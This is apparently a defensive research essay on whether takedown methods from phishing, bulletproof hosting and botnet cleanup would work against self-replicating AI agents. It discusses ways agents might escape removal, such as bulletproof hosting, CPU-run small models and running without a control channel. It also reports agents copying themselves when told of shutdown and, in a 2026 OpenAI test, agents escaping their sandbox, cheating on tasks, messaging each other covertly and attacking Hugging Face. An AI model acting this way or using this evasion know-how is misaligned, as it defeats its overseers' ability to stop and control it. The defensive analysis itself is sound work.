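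The copying rate may not stay constant either. 华尔街见闻 reports that when earlier copies left notes on the problems they had solved, the share of successful installations rose from 45% to as much as 84%. If the number of attempts stayed the same, the copying rate would nearly double without any improvement in the model. Removal might also provoke more copying. In some of Pan and colleagues' trials, an agent learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself to another machine without being told to. That was in a constructed scenario, and according to Air and colleagues, AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a more direct test and is one of the few works to put an agent in an environment where an automated process keeps shutting down its services.

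### What hardware does to the copying rate

A copy that carries its own model can only move to machines with enough memory to run it, and moving the model takes time. The larger Qwen model is 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to transfer between data centres at one gigabit per second, but more than 13 hours to upload from a home connection at 20 megabits per second. A network operator could also notice a transfer of that size or a sudden rise in GPU use. Air and colleagues caution that both are routine at companies that work with AI, and that their agents varied how they moved the files.

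Guan and colleagues' worm partly avoids this limit. It runs the model on the infected machines that have a GPU, and copies on weaker machines send their questions there, so most infected machines need very little computing power. This resembles rock-phish, with the GPU machines as the main servers, except that the worm can add a main server whenever it takes over another GPU machine. If defenders found and removed all the GPU machines, the remaining copies would have no model to query, but if they removed only the weaker machines, the worm could replace them.

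Household devices are plentiful but very slow. Zhou and Freeman connected 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them at 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. If making one new copy required 100,000 tokens of output (an assumed figure), the 15 boxes would need about three days. The researchers estimate, according to 华尔街见闻, that two million such devices would provide about as much computing power as 40 H100s, the type of data-centre GPU that Air and colleagues used for their larger model. A population of that size would be hard to remove but would have less computing power than many small companies.

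Agents that do not carry a model escape these limits. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program whose character and instructions are stored in a few small text files. Hardware would hardly slow their copying. The post also warns that such agents could evolve. If copies differ slightly, those that happen to avoid removal will leave more successors, and the mean lifetime of the copies will rise.

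These copies still need someone to supply the model, which can break the assumption that removals are independent. If a thousand copies share one stolen key, the company can stop them all by revoking it. If each copy has found its own key or its own open model server, the company or the server's owner has to cut them off one at a time.

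## Hosts that refuse, and borders that slow removal

Most hosts in the phishing record did not want to keep fake bank pages online, even if they took days to remove them. Others sell bulletproof hosting, promising to ignore or evade abuse complaints, and their customers include phishers, spammers and botnet operators. Sending notices to these hosts achieves little, so defenders have to act against the hosts themselves or the companies that supply them.

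### How the business works

The first bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao et al., 2017) describes extreme cases in which hosts keep their machines in bunkers with armed guards. But a host with its own network is easy to identify, because all the abuse comes from one group of addresses. Other networks can block the whole group, and upstream networks may end their contracts with the host. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) notes that frequent changes of upstream network can also help identify such a host.

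Many hosts therefore stopped owning machines. They rent servers from lawful companies and resell them to criminals, whose traffic mixes with that of ordinary customers. The security company Trend Micro found that many bulletproof hosts own no servers or data centres and act only as a marketplace.

Alrwais and colleagues tested how hard it was to become a reseller. They applied to two providers, ColoCrossing and Voxility, using a false name and address and a working phone number. Within days they had a server from each, for $79 and $215 a month. One provider checked the phone number with a text message, and the other made a call that was mostly a sales pitch. Many providers of this type also leave abuse complaints to their resellers, so a bulletproof host may be the one handling complaints about itself.

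The researchers then trained a program to recognise blocks of addresses that behaved like known bulletproof hosting. Between December 2015 and August 2016 it flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks, and more than half of those blocks were in just 50 networks. The true number could be higher or lower, because the program recognised only a third of the blocks that the researchers had rented from bulletproof hosts and flagged 43% of one set that they had labelled as clean.

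When defenders blocklist an address, the host can move the customer to another. This happened with three of the researchers' own purchases. Domains that moved used three address blocks on average and lasted 6.7 months. Moving probably helped them survive, but a domain that lasts longer also has more chances to move.

### Inside MaxiDed

Outsiders rarely see a bulletproof host's accounts. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police seized the servers of MaxiDed, a host registered in Dominica. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed the company's records going back to 2011.

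MaxiDed worked like an online marketplace. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers they could rent from lawful hosting companies, and each listing stated what kinds of abuse the customer could commit. The customer paid in advance, the merchant rented the server, and MaxiDed kept 20%. If the hosting company shut the server down, the customer lost the money.

MaxiDed helped customers recover, sometimes for a fee. One customer had to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to get a suspended server back. Another admitted running a botnet's control server and asked for a clean installation, which the operator promised within minutes.

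| What the package allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Shut down early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% |
| Hiding the customer's traffic, large-scale file sharing | $55 | 90 days | 23% |
| Spam tools, fake pharmacies, ignoring copyright complaints | $108 | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning the internet | $164 | 46 days | 15% |
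| Sending traffic with a forged address | $174 | 31 days | 19% |

Each row is named after the riskiest activity allowed in it, and phishing falls in the fourth. Before the lease ended, the real providers shut down about 20% of the servers sold for abuse, hardly more than the 16% for servers sold without permission for abuse, some of which customers abused anyway. The other 80% ran at least until the end of their leases, which typically lasted one to three months. By comparison, half of ordinary phishing sites in 2007 were gone within 20 hours of the first report. The gap is very large, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a server can outlast the pages on it.

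Customers managed the remaining risk by taking shorter leases for riskier work. Those in the riskiest group lost a median of six days when a provider shut them down. Noroozian and colleagues think the name "bulletproof" is misleading because the servers were cheap and disposable rather than well protected.

Putting pressure on the suppliers would have been difficult. The servers came from 394 lawful providers, and although 15 of these supplied half of the servers sold for abuse, the merchants had hundreds of alternatives. Customers bought only about a fifth of the packages that allowed abuse, so plenty of supply was left. Two merchants made 70% of the sales, but nobody could have identified them without the seized records. Noroozian and colleagues looked up 220 of the servers in the public registers of address holders. The registers listed only the lawful provider for 76% of them and never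 listed MaxiDed. Blocklists also missed most of the abuse. In 2016, none of the blocklists in the study flagged more than 85 of the 985 customer addresses in the data.

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years but made only about $280,000 in profit before staff and office costs, and it lost $306,000 in 2017. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that even a small rise in costs could make such a host unsustainable. But MaxiDed's owners also used its servers to run a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child sexual abuse images. That service made $4.4 million and never paid the roughly $400,000 it owed MaxiDed. Owners who use a host to support a more profitable crime may keep it going at a loss.

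### Disconnection

The upstream networks that connect a host to the internet can take all of its customers offline at once. In 2008, McColo, a hosting company in California, had two upstream networks, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. McColo hosted fake pharmacies, sites with child abuse images and the control servers of several botnets, and complaints had been ineffective. Both networks cut McColo off on 11 November after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

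When the hosting company McColo was shut down, six major botnets lost contact with the machines they controlled, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009). The email security company IronPort saw spam fall 41% the next day, from a daily average of 190 billion messages to a rate of 112 billion, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*. Other reports put the fall at two-thirds. Clayton confirmed a clear drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, where messages to nonexistent addresses fell from as many as 900,000 on some days to around 50,000 a day.

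Spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). If it fell by two-thirds, stayed there for two weeks and then rose steadily, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of spam. That is a substantial benefit from two companies' decisions, but the botnet operators still had their infected machines and only needed new places to control them from.

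A modern McColo might be harder to cut off, because upstream networks do not always cooperate. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks cybercrime, found more than a dozen high-risk hosts connected through one German company, aurologic. Some had no other route to the internet. One of these hosts, the Russian company Aeza, moved to aurologic after another network dropped it in 2024. Aurologic's chief executive has defended the connection, citing low volumes of abuse and compliance with German law.

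### Sanctions

Sanctions on a host bar people and companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with it. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the Russian hosts Zservers in February 2025 and Media Land that November. The effects of sanctions are better documented for Aeza and for Stark Industries, a host registered in Britain.

The United States sanctioned Aeza on 1 July 2025. Within 24 hours, Recorded Future saw Aeza begin moving its American addresses to a Serbian company registered hours after the announcement. A British company, Hypercore, appeared two days later, and on 20 July the security company Silent Push detected more of Aeza's addresses moving to Hypercore's network. In November, about half of Aeza's address blocks still reached the internet through aurologic. In December, Vejnbender (2025) reported in *From Darknet to Disinfo* that Europe had taken no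 action against Aeza.

Stark moved before the sanctions were imposed. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* reconstructs most of the sequence below from public registers. A network number identifies a host's network to the rest of the internet.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April 2025 | Stark transfers most of a group of Russian address blocks to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company set up in February |
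| 8 May | Radio Free Europe reports, from a leaked document, that the EU plans to sanction the two brothers behind Stark |
| 16 May | Stark's network number now belongs to a related company, PQ Hosting Plus |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and the brothers, but not its parent company |
| 29 May | The parent company announces that everything has moved to a new brand, THE.Hosting, run by the Dutch company WorkTitans |
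| 24 June | WorkTitans has its own network number |
| August to October | Scanning traffic shifts from the old network number to the new one |

The last row comes from *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* by ELLIO, a security company that runs decoy servers to record attempts to break in. THE.Hosting's traffic to these decoys peaked in November and December at more than two million scanning sessions a month. Recorded Future judged the sanctions largely ineffective. Stark controlled its own address blocks, so it could reassign them to new companies, and the registry that allocates addresses in Europe did not stop it.

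Botnet figures show the same pattern. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) lists 931 control servers newly found on Stark's network in the first half of 2026, the second-highest count in the world. Aeza had 204, down from 214 in the previous six months. The total across all networks fell by 30% between the two periods, so Aeza's share rose.

### Seizures and arrests

On 18 May 2026, about a year after the EU sanctions, Dutch investigators raided two data centres, seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a cybercrime news site, reports that the two men jointly controlled WorkTitans and that one of them also owned MIRhosting, the company that connected WorkTitans to the internet. MIRhosting's owner denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions and says the business had changed hands before the sanctions.

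The raid did not stop the scanning. ELLIO's decoys recorded 20 attacking addresses from THE.Hosting on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. Eight days later, the network was still announcing 484 address blocks to the rest of the internet. But about a third of the address ranges ELLIO had seen it use in the previous 90 days had gone offline, and none of those had reappeared under another network number. ELLIO concluded the operation had shrunk but not moved. A few dozen scanning addresses are a poor measure of how many customers lost their servers, so the raid may have done more damage than we can infer from the scanning.

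A seizure also takes the data stored on the machines. THE.Hosting told customers that it could not recover the lost data on their servers. An operator who kept the only copy of an agent's memory there would have lost it. A sanctioned host, by contrast, can move its customers' files along with its address blocks.

The Dutch case also makes the sanctions look more useful than they did in 2025. Because of the sanctions, investigators could arrest the men on suspicion of making resources available to sanctioned entities, and did not have to show that the men took part in any attack.

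Arresting a host's owners doesn't necessarily close it. Russian police arrested Aeza's two founders in April 2025, yet the company still reorganised within a day of the American sanctions three months later. At MaxiDed, police seized the platform as well as arresting the people who ran it, and the marketplace closed. But Noroozian and colleagues expected its merchants to survive, because they had their own arrangements with suppliers and could sell through another marketplace.

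### Where borders matter

Jurisdictional arbitrage means placing infrastructure where removal is slow or unlikely. Bulletproof hosts openly compete on it. Many of their advertisements name the country where the equipment is located, according to the security company TrendAI, and the hosts appear to know how local police respond to requests from abroad.

Even so, much of the infrastructure is in countries with capable police. Of the 14,952 botnet control servers that Spamhaus found in the first half of 2026, 28% were in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. Russia had 3% and the Seychelles just over 1%. The counts show that a foreign operator can work from servers in the United States or the Netherlands, though the high shares may reflect those countries' large hosting industries rather than a preference among criminals. MaxiDed's customers had the most servers for abuse in Moldova,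 followed by Russia and then the United States.

Borders matter much less when a host is willing to act on a notice. In 2007, phishing sites on the two free hosts with Russian domain names, pochta.ru and by.ru, lasted on average at most an hour longer than those on the Italian host alice.it.

Once a host refuses, defenders usually need a court or a police force in the right country, which takes much longer. Requests through foreign police forces can take three months, and a 2013 review for the US president found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign governments' formal requests for evidence. Police had been intercepting MaxiDed's main server for more than two years before they took it down.

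The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, is meant to speed up cooperation between countries. It requires member countries to maintain a 24-hour contact point and to help one another preserve and collect electronic evidence. But it needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and it deals mainly with evidence and prosecution rather than removing servers. It also cannot make a government act quickly against a host which that government would prefer to leave alone.

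Uncooperative hosts still have limits, which tend to follow the interests of the local authorities. One MaxiDed advertisement for a server in Saudi Arabia allowed spam tools but banned child abuse images and anti-government sites. Aeza's founders faced charges in Russia over a drug marketplace that served Russians, not over the malware that Western governments complained about. An AI agent might therefore be protected for years if it attacked only foreign targets, but could lose that protection within days if it caused harm in the host's country.

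### Would a bulletproof host protect an AI agent?

Any of MaxiDed's servers could have hosted an agent program that calls a model elsewhere, but the host would then protect only the program, not its access to the model. The protection is much stronger when the model runs on the same machine, which normally requires a GPU.

A host that refuses takedown requests would face higher costs if it offered GPUs. At the hourly prices Air and colleagues reported, renting data-centre GPUs for their models would cost roughly $730 to $5,800 a month, compared with MaxiDed's median price of $146 for a dedicated server that allowed abuse. A host that resold rented GPUs would also have fewer suppliers, and those suppliers would have more reason to check who was renting such expensive machines.

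A host could buy the hardware instead, but it would then have a lot to lose in a raid. At an assumed $30,000 each, the GPUs for one eight-GPU machine would cost $240,000, nearly as much as MaxiDed earned in seven years. A criminal group with other income could still afford them. The profits from the file-sharing service that MaxiDed's owners ran would have bought the GPUs for 18 such machines.

There appears to be no published count of bulletproof hosts that offer data-centre GPUs. Export restrictions should make these GPUs scarcer in some of the countries where hosts are least likely to cooperate, but smuggling weakens the restrictions. WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls, reports that Dutch investigators suspect a man of selling at least $24 million of sanctioned graphics cards and motherboards to Russian buyers through Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus.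 A tenth of $24 million would buy about 80 GPUs at the assumed price, enough to run at least 40 copies of the models that Air and colleagues tested.

### The case that small models remove the advantage

An ordinary server without a GPU can run a model from its main memory, but more slowly. For each token, the processor has to read the parameters it is using, so memory speed limits how many tokens the server can produce per second. The table assumes that memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, a modest figure for a rented server, and that the two smaller models are compressed to half a byte per parameter. The last column assumes that making one new copy takes 100,000 tokens, as in the earlier calculation for TV boxes.

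| Model | Size of the weights | Highest possible speed | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 4.5 gigabytes | 11 tokens a second | 2.5 hours |
| 27 billion parameters | 13.5 gigabytes | 3.7 tokens a second | 7.5 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 gigabytes | 5 tokens a second | 5.6 hours |

The largest model is faster than the middle one because it uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token. It needs a server with more than 119 gigabytes of memory, and many hosting companies rent such servers without a GPU.

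The case against relying on scarce hardware is therefore fairly strong. If Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its attempts, as it did in Air and colleagues' test, it would need about a day of computing on an ordinary server to produce one copy, well below the break-even time of about two and a half days under the 2007 removal times. An agent on a MaxiDed server would also have had about an 80% chance of running for its whole lease.

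These speeds are upper limits. An agent reads far more than it writes, and without a GPU, a processor can take minutes to read a long web page or a command's output, so a task could realistically take several times longer. Compression can also make a model less reliable. For work that needs a frontier model, the hardware requirement still gives defenders an advantage they never had against phishing. That advantage will shrink if small models keep improving.

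Even a slow agent could be valuable to an operator as a reserve. According to Trend Micro, criminals already use hacked machines for short-lived jobs, where losing a machine matters little to them. An operator could run copies of an agent on hacked machines too, and keep one copy, with its weights and memory, on a bulletproof server. Defenders might remove all the others within days, but the operator could start again from the copy the host refused to take down.

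## Infected and home machines

When an operator runs agents on hacked computers, the owners usually don't know. They haven't knowingly broken any contract and still need their machines, so nobody can delete the machine the way a web host deletes a fraudster's account. If the machine is in someone's home, the internet provider is often the only company that can contact the owner, and it has little reason to. A warning can lead to a long support call, and a customer who loses their connection may switch to a competitor. The provider also sees only the household's connection, so it often can't tell whether the infected device is a laptop, a router or a security camera.

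These machines are also spread across many networks. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) traced devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and other household equipment. Its operators control the infected devices as a group, called a botnet. Between January 2016 and April 2018, the infected devices appeared in more than 21,000 networks, and about 88% of their addresses belonged to home broadband customers. By comparison, 15 suppliers provided half of the servers that MaxiDed sold for abuse.

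### Taking over the control channel

Defenders can take over a botnet's control channel or clean the infected machines. Taking over the channel is much faster because one operation can affect every machine, but the machines stay infected.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Each infected machine used a formula to generate 250 new domain names a day and tried to contact them. The operators needed to register only one of those names to send new instructions. A group of companies and researchers worked out the formula and began registering or blocking the names in advance, but they had to get every name every day. In March 2009, two small mistakes let the operators reach some of the machines and install a version that generated 50,000 names a day. The defenders still kept the operators from controlling most of the botnet,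 and the operators eventually abandoned it.

The defenders pointed the domain names they held at a sinkhole, a server that records which machines try to make contact. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used those records to follow the botnet for almost six years. The number of infected machines kept growing until about the end of 2010, nearly two years after the defenders stepped in. The worm could spread without new commands, and the botnet seems to have stopped growing only when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines.

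Later operations dealt with botnets whose operators were still active.

| Target | What defenders did | What came back | Time until it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, June 2014 | Redirected infected machines to a sinkhole | A rewritten version on newly infected machines | About six weeks |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Seized servers, then removed the malware from infected machines | A new botnet, started from machines infected with other malware | Nearly ten months |
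| Operation Endgame, May 2024 | Seized more than 100 servers and 2,000 domains used by several kinds of malware | Bumblebee, one of the kinds targeted | About five months |

GameOver Zeus stole banking details. The machines it infected passed instructions to one another, so defenders had no single server to seize, but they still managed to redirect the machines. The US Justice Department said in July 2014 that the number of infected machines had fallen by 31% since the operation began. Asghari and colleagues describe the operation as a tug of war rather than a definitive takedown.

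Emotet stayed offline the longest of the three, and only its takedown included large-scale removal of malware from victims' machines. When its operators returned, they had to build a new botnet instead of reconnecting to the old one. Three cases are too few to show that cleaning the machines kept Emotet offline longer. In all three, people who could write new malware were still free.

Police have repeated Operation Endgame against other malware. Arnold (2026), writing for Spamhaus, a nonprofit that tracks online abuse, says that another round in late 2025 coincided with stronger action by some legitimate hosts and the takedown of CrazyRDP, a bulletproof host in the Netherlands. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* for July to December 2025 reports 21,425 botnet control servers, up from 17,258 in the previous six months. The number then fell to 14,952 in the first half of 2026, which Spamhaus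 compares with the level in the first half of 2024, when Endgame began. The count was therefore roughly the same after two years of the operation, though it might have been much higher without the police action. It also does not measure how many machines are infected.

### Cleaning the machines

Conficker is a good test of cleaning because its operators had abandoned it and were no longer interfering. Asghari and colleagues compared the decline in infections across 62 countries, using the average number of addresses that reached the sinkhole per hour. A weekly count would have been misleading because some providers keep changing their customers' addresses. In Germany this typically happened every 24 hours, so one machine could look like seven over a week. The hourly average misses machines that are switched off, but it gives a fairer comparison of how fast infections fell.

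After the peak, the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 37% a year. At that rate, the number halves in about 18 months and falls by 90% in almost five years. The decline was 23% a year in the slowest countries and over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Cleanup appeared even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP, so much of the decline may have come from people buying new computers.

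Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries. The comparison included so few countries that a modest benefit could have been undetectable, but a large one should have been visible.

Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had sent providers the Conficker data. The providers may have ignored it because nobody controlled the botnet any more. But a machine that still has Conficker is probably open to other malware. About 15% of the addresses in the GameOver Zeus sinkhole in late 2014 also appeared in Conficker's. The overlap was 6% when the researchers matched addresses day by day, which reduces the errors caused by machines changing addresses.

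Çetin and colleagues tested a stronger measure with a European internet provider that had several million customers. The provider could put a customer with an infected device into a "walled garden", which blocked everything except 41 websites, such as webmail, online banking and sources of cleanup tools. Anyone on the connection who tried to open another page saw a warning and instructions. Customers could restore their own connection by describing on a form how they had fixed the problem, but they lost this option after being quarantined twice within 30 days.

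From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, an email or no notification for 14 days. They then watched for another 21 days and counted any device that reappeared as never cleaned.

| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 5 days | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, with an email | 40 | 88% | 92% | 26 hours |
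| Email only | 40 | 55% | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 60% | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine clearly worked better than leaving customers alone, while emailing them made no measurable difference. The percentages understate the benefit of quarantine against malware that copies itself, because a quarantined device can't infect strangers' devices even if its owner takes a week to fix it.

The recovery rate was high among customers who heard nothing partly because Mirai does not survive a restart, so people can remove it by unplugging the device, even if they don't know it is infected. Business customers of the same provider, who probably restart their equipment less often, stayed infected for a median of 198 hours. A restart leaves the device as vulnerable as before, and in the laboratory Mirai reinfected devices within minutes. Yet only 5 of 97 quarantined customers in an earlier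 part of the study were infected again in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not find a satisfactory explanation for this low reinfection rate.

The provider could quarantine only the customers it knew were infected, and it relied on daily reports from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that collects data on infected machines. Those reports covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers saw each day by monitoring unused internet addresses, which Mirai's random scans also reach. The provider also didn't quarantine its business customers or those of its cheaper brand. Quarantine could therefore miss most infections on a provider's network, even if it clears 92% of the devices the provider acts on.

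Conficker is probably a better guide than Mirai to an AI agent that saves itself to disk, since a restart would remove neither Conficker nor the agent. Conficker also blocked Windows updates and disabled antivirus programs. But an agent running a large model would noticeably slow a home computer, which might lead some owners to investigate sooner.

### Removing malware downloads

Defenders can slow a botnet's growth by removing the web pages where new victims download its malware, many of which are on hacked websites. URLhaus, a project of the security group abuse.ch, collects the addresses of these pages and reports them to hosting providers. abuse.ch (2019) reported that the pages stayed active for an average of 8 days and 10 hours, more than three times the mean for ordinary phishing sites in 2007.

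The true average may have been longer than the published one, possibly because the published average left out sites that were still online. Researchers were submitting about 300 malware sites a day, and between 4,000 and 5,000 were active on a typical day. For the number of active sites to stay at that level, the average site would have to last between 13 and 17 days.

Providers' response times varied a great deal. Two large Chinese networks took well over a month on average, but another network in China took about three and a half days, so being in China does not by itself explain the delay. The Italian host Criticalcase took under 22 hours. ColoCrossing, one of the two companies from which Alrwais and colleagues rented a server under a false name, took more than 16 days. abuse.ch (2018) found that, of more than 600 providers it had notified, only 104 reacted within six hours on average,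 and 13 within one hour.

These figures are old, but there doesn't seem to be a newer average. The *Statistics* page for abuse.ch's URLhaus shows only a notice that its figures are unavailable. The slow removals fit the pattern in the 2008 study of incentives, since a malware download usually doesn't imitate a bank that would pay to have it removed.

### Borrowed model servers

An attacker can use an open model server without infecting it. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case that the security company Sysdig saw on 12 June 2026, in which somebody used an exposed Ollama server to run an automated attack tool. At each stage, the tool prompted the model to interpret the latest findings and choose the next step. The tool ran for about eight and a half hours, then returned two days later from three other addresses.

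Every target was on a private practice network, so the tool was not attacking real victims. The developer may have had a legitimate purpose, although using somebody else's server without permission is illegal. But the tool was improving quickly. It gained new stages during the first session, and the version that returned had all of them from the start.

In another case, Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, caught three operators using its decoy servers in spring 2026. One directed an agent at a real target, a French auction site, before Zenity blocked the attempt. A second operator sent the model 150 attack tools but no target.

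In October, Priti More and Susmit Yenkar of Symantec's Threat Hunter Team published research on an agent that looks for open model servers and uses them to plan attacks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the agent had instructions to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, infect other machines and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Symantec captured the instructions through a decoy that did not carry them out. The instructions show what the operators wanted the agent to do, but not whether it has infected any machines.

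An owner can stop this kind of use in minutes by closing the server to outsiders, but Clark points out that the owner of an exposed server is usually not watching it. A victim whose cloud login is stolen would likely notice the charges, which Sysdig estimated in 2024 could reach $46,000 a day, but an attacker who uses a model on the owner's own hardware generates no such bill.

Closing one server also does little to stop the attacker. According to Zenity Labs, these servers keep no memory between requests, so the attacker's program sends the agent's full instructions and conversation each time. If a server disappears, the program can send the same material to another and continue. If each step takes ten seconds, 100,000 steps would take nearly 12 days. Half of the open servers in Xu and colleagues' scans responded on five days or fewer, so a program running that long would probably have to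 switch servers.

This reverses the rock-phish gang's arrangement, in which the hacked machines were replaceable and the main servers held everything of value. Here the model servers are replaceable, and the attacker's own program holds the instructions and the memory. Defenders would therefore do better to trace the program than to close model servers one by one. Each request can help them do this because it contains the full instructions, which may reveal the target and sometimes the attacker. One operator that Zenity caught had accidentally included a GitHub username, which led to an account that was probably the operator's.

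Some attackers infect model servers. Akamai, which runs a large content-delivery network, found malware on one of its decoys. The malware enters through Ollama, mines cryptocurrency and lets its operator run commands on the machine. Infected machines communicate directly with one another, so there is no single control address to block. Akamai does not say how many machines are infected. The malware does not use the models on the server, but an operator with that level of access could install an AI agent instead of a mining program.

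The installer for the malware Akamai describes fetches the main program from a download site. Removing that site would prevent new infections until the operator set up another, but it would not affect machines that are already infected. Akamai suggests examining the memory of an infected machine, which may contain a list of the others it contacts.

### Which botnet remedies would work on agents

Taking over the control channel would work well against agents that wait for orders. But the evidence from GameOver Zeus suggests that an operator who remains free could return within weeks. Defenders would need to use that time to clean the machines.

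Provider quarantine is the most promising remedy for agents on home connections, and the only one here supported by a randomised experiment. A provider needs only good evidence that something on the connection is attacking others, and doesn't have to identify the program or the device. But providers would have to start confirming that a person had filled in the form to restore the connection, since an agent that can use a browser could fill it in too. They would also have to remove webmail from the list of permitted sites, because an agent with an email account might use it to stay in contact with other copies.

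Quarantining a server is harder to justify than quarantining a household, because the server's owner may have customers who depend on it. Hosting providers can also pause the machine.

Remote disinfection, which removes malware without waiting for the owner to act, has worked on a large scale. After police took control of Emotet's servers, they used the malware's update system to send a replacement file to infected machines around the world. The file removed Emotet on 25 April 2021 but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

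Altering somebody's computer without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the purpose is to clean it. In the United States, a 2016 rule change allowed one judge to approve remote searches of hacked computers in many districts at once, and the FBI has since used warrants to delete malware. But an American warrant gives no authority over machines in other countries. In the Emotet operation, police got around part of this problem by placing their file on servers in their own jurisdictions, and the infected machines downloaded it themselves.

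Removing software remotely also has technical limits. In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI removed malware from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers had been using. The protection it added against reinfection lasted only until the owner restarted the router, and most of the routers were too old to receive security updates. With an AI agent, police would also have to avoid deleting a model that the owner had installed for a lawful purpose. A single removal program would be less reliable if copies of the agent had renamed or moved their files.

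Patching carries less legal risk because owners or software makers do it themselves, but it works slowly. Conficker spread widely even though the patch was released first, and a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. An agent that can find a different weakness on each machine, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, would make any single patch less effective. Patching would still reduce the number of machines the agent could enter.

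The model servers that Sysdig and Zenity studied are open because of how their owners set them up, not because of a software flaw that a patch could fix. The makers of the software could require a password by default, which would protect new installations without relying on each owner. It would do much less for existing ones, given how few of the vulnerable servers in Xu and colleagues' scans were upgraded.

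### Agents that need no control channel

An ordinary infected machine can do damage without new orders, as machines infected with Conficker did by continuing to spread it, but it can only do what the malware was programmed to do. An agent with its own model could choose new targets and try another method when one failed. If defenders cut its control channel, it could keep following its last instructions. Its operator might not be able to stop it either, so arresting that person would prevent new launches but leave the existing copies running.

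Defenders would also lose much of their information. A sinkhole records the address of each infected machine that tries to contact its operator, and providers can use these addresses to decide whom to quarantine. If agents never contact an operator for orders, defenders have to find them through their attacks. Defenders can detect Mirai because it scans at random and hits decoys and unused addresses, but an agent that picked its targets carefully would send much less traffic to those addresses.

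Removing Emotet also depended on its control channel. If an agent accepts no outside instructions, police would have no update system to take over. They would have to break into each machine some other way, which raises harder legal questions and could damage the machine.

Independence would put the agents at a disadvantage. Zhou and Freeman's test copies installed themselves more successfully when earlier copies left them notes, which agents without any shared channel could not do. Each agent would also need enough hardware to run its own model. If it used a model elsewhere, defenders could trace and cut off that connection. A criminal who wanted to make money would need a way to receive stolen data or payments, and investigators could follow that connection even if the criminal never sent the agents orders. An agent spreading without an operator would have no such connection to a criminal.

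If defenders had to clear such agents one machine at a time, the population's survival would depend largely on how quickly they did so. Conficker's rate of decline in the median country implies that an infection lasted about two years on average, or somewhat less if some machines were reinfected. If agents lasted as long, each would need to make only one new copy every two years to maintain the population.

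## What happened when AI deployments had to be stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident provides the closest thing yet to a takedown record for AI, because somebody had to notice the agents, shut them out and work out who was running them. Both companies published dated accounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides a partial outside check. The three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to analyse about 1,300 agents' logs.

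OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it had switched off the usual safeguards. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages through Artifactory, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got in by combining credentials exposed online with previously unknown software flaws.

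### The earlier chances to stop it

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before. In late May, an internal team noticed one agent using the message board and others reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

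Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board.

This was a takedown of a control channel, and it lasted about two days. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild, and had a new message board by that afternoon. They now wrote their messages in folder names instead of in files.

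Wiping the board removed the messages but not what the model had learned. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while the old board was in use. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model.

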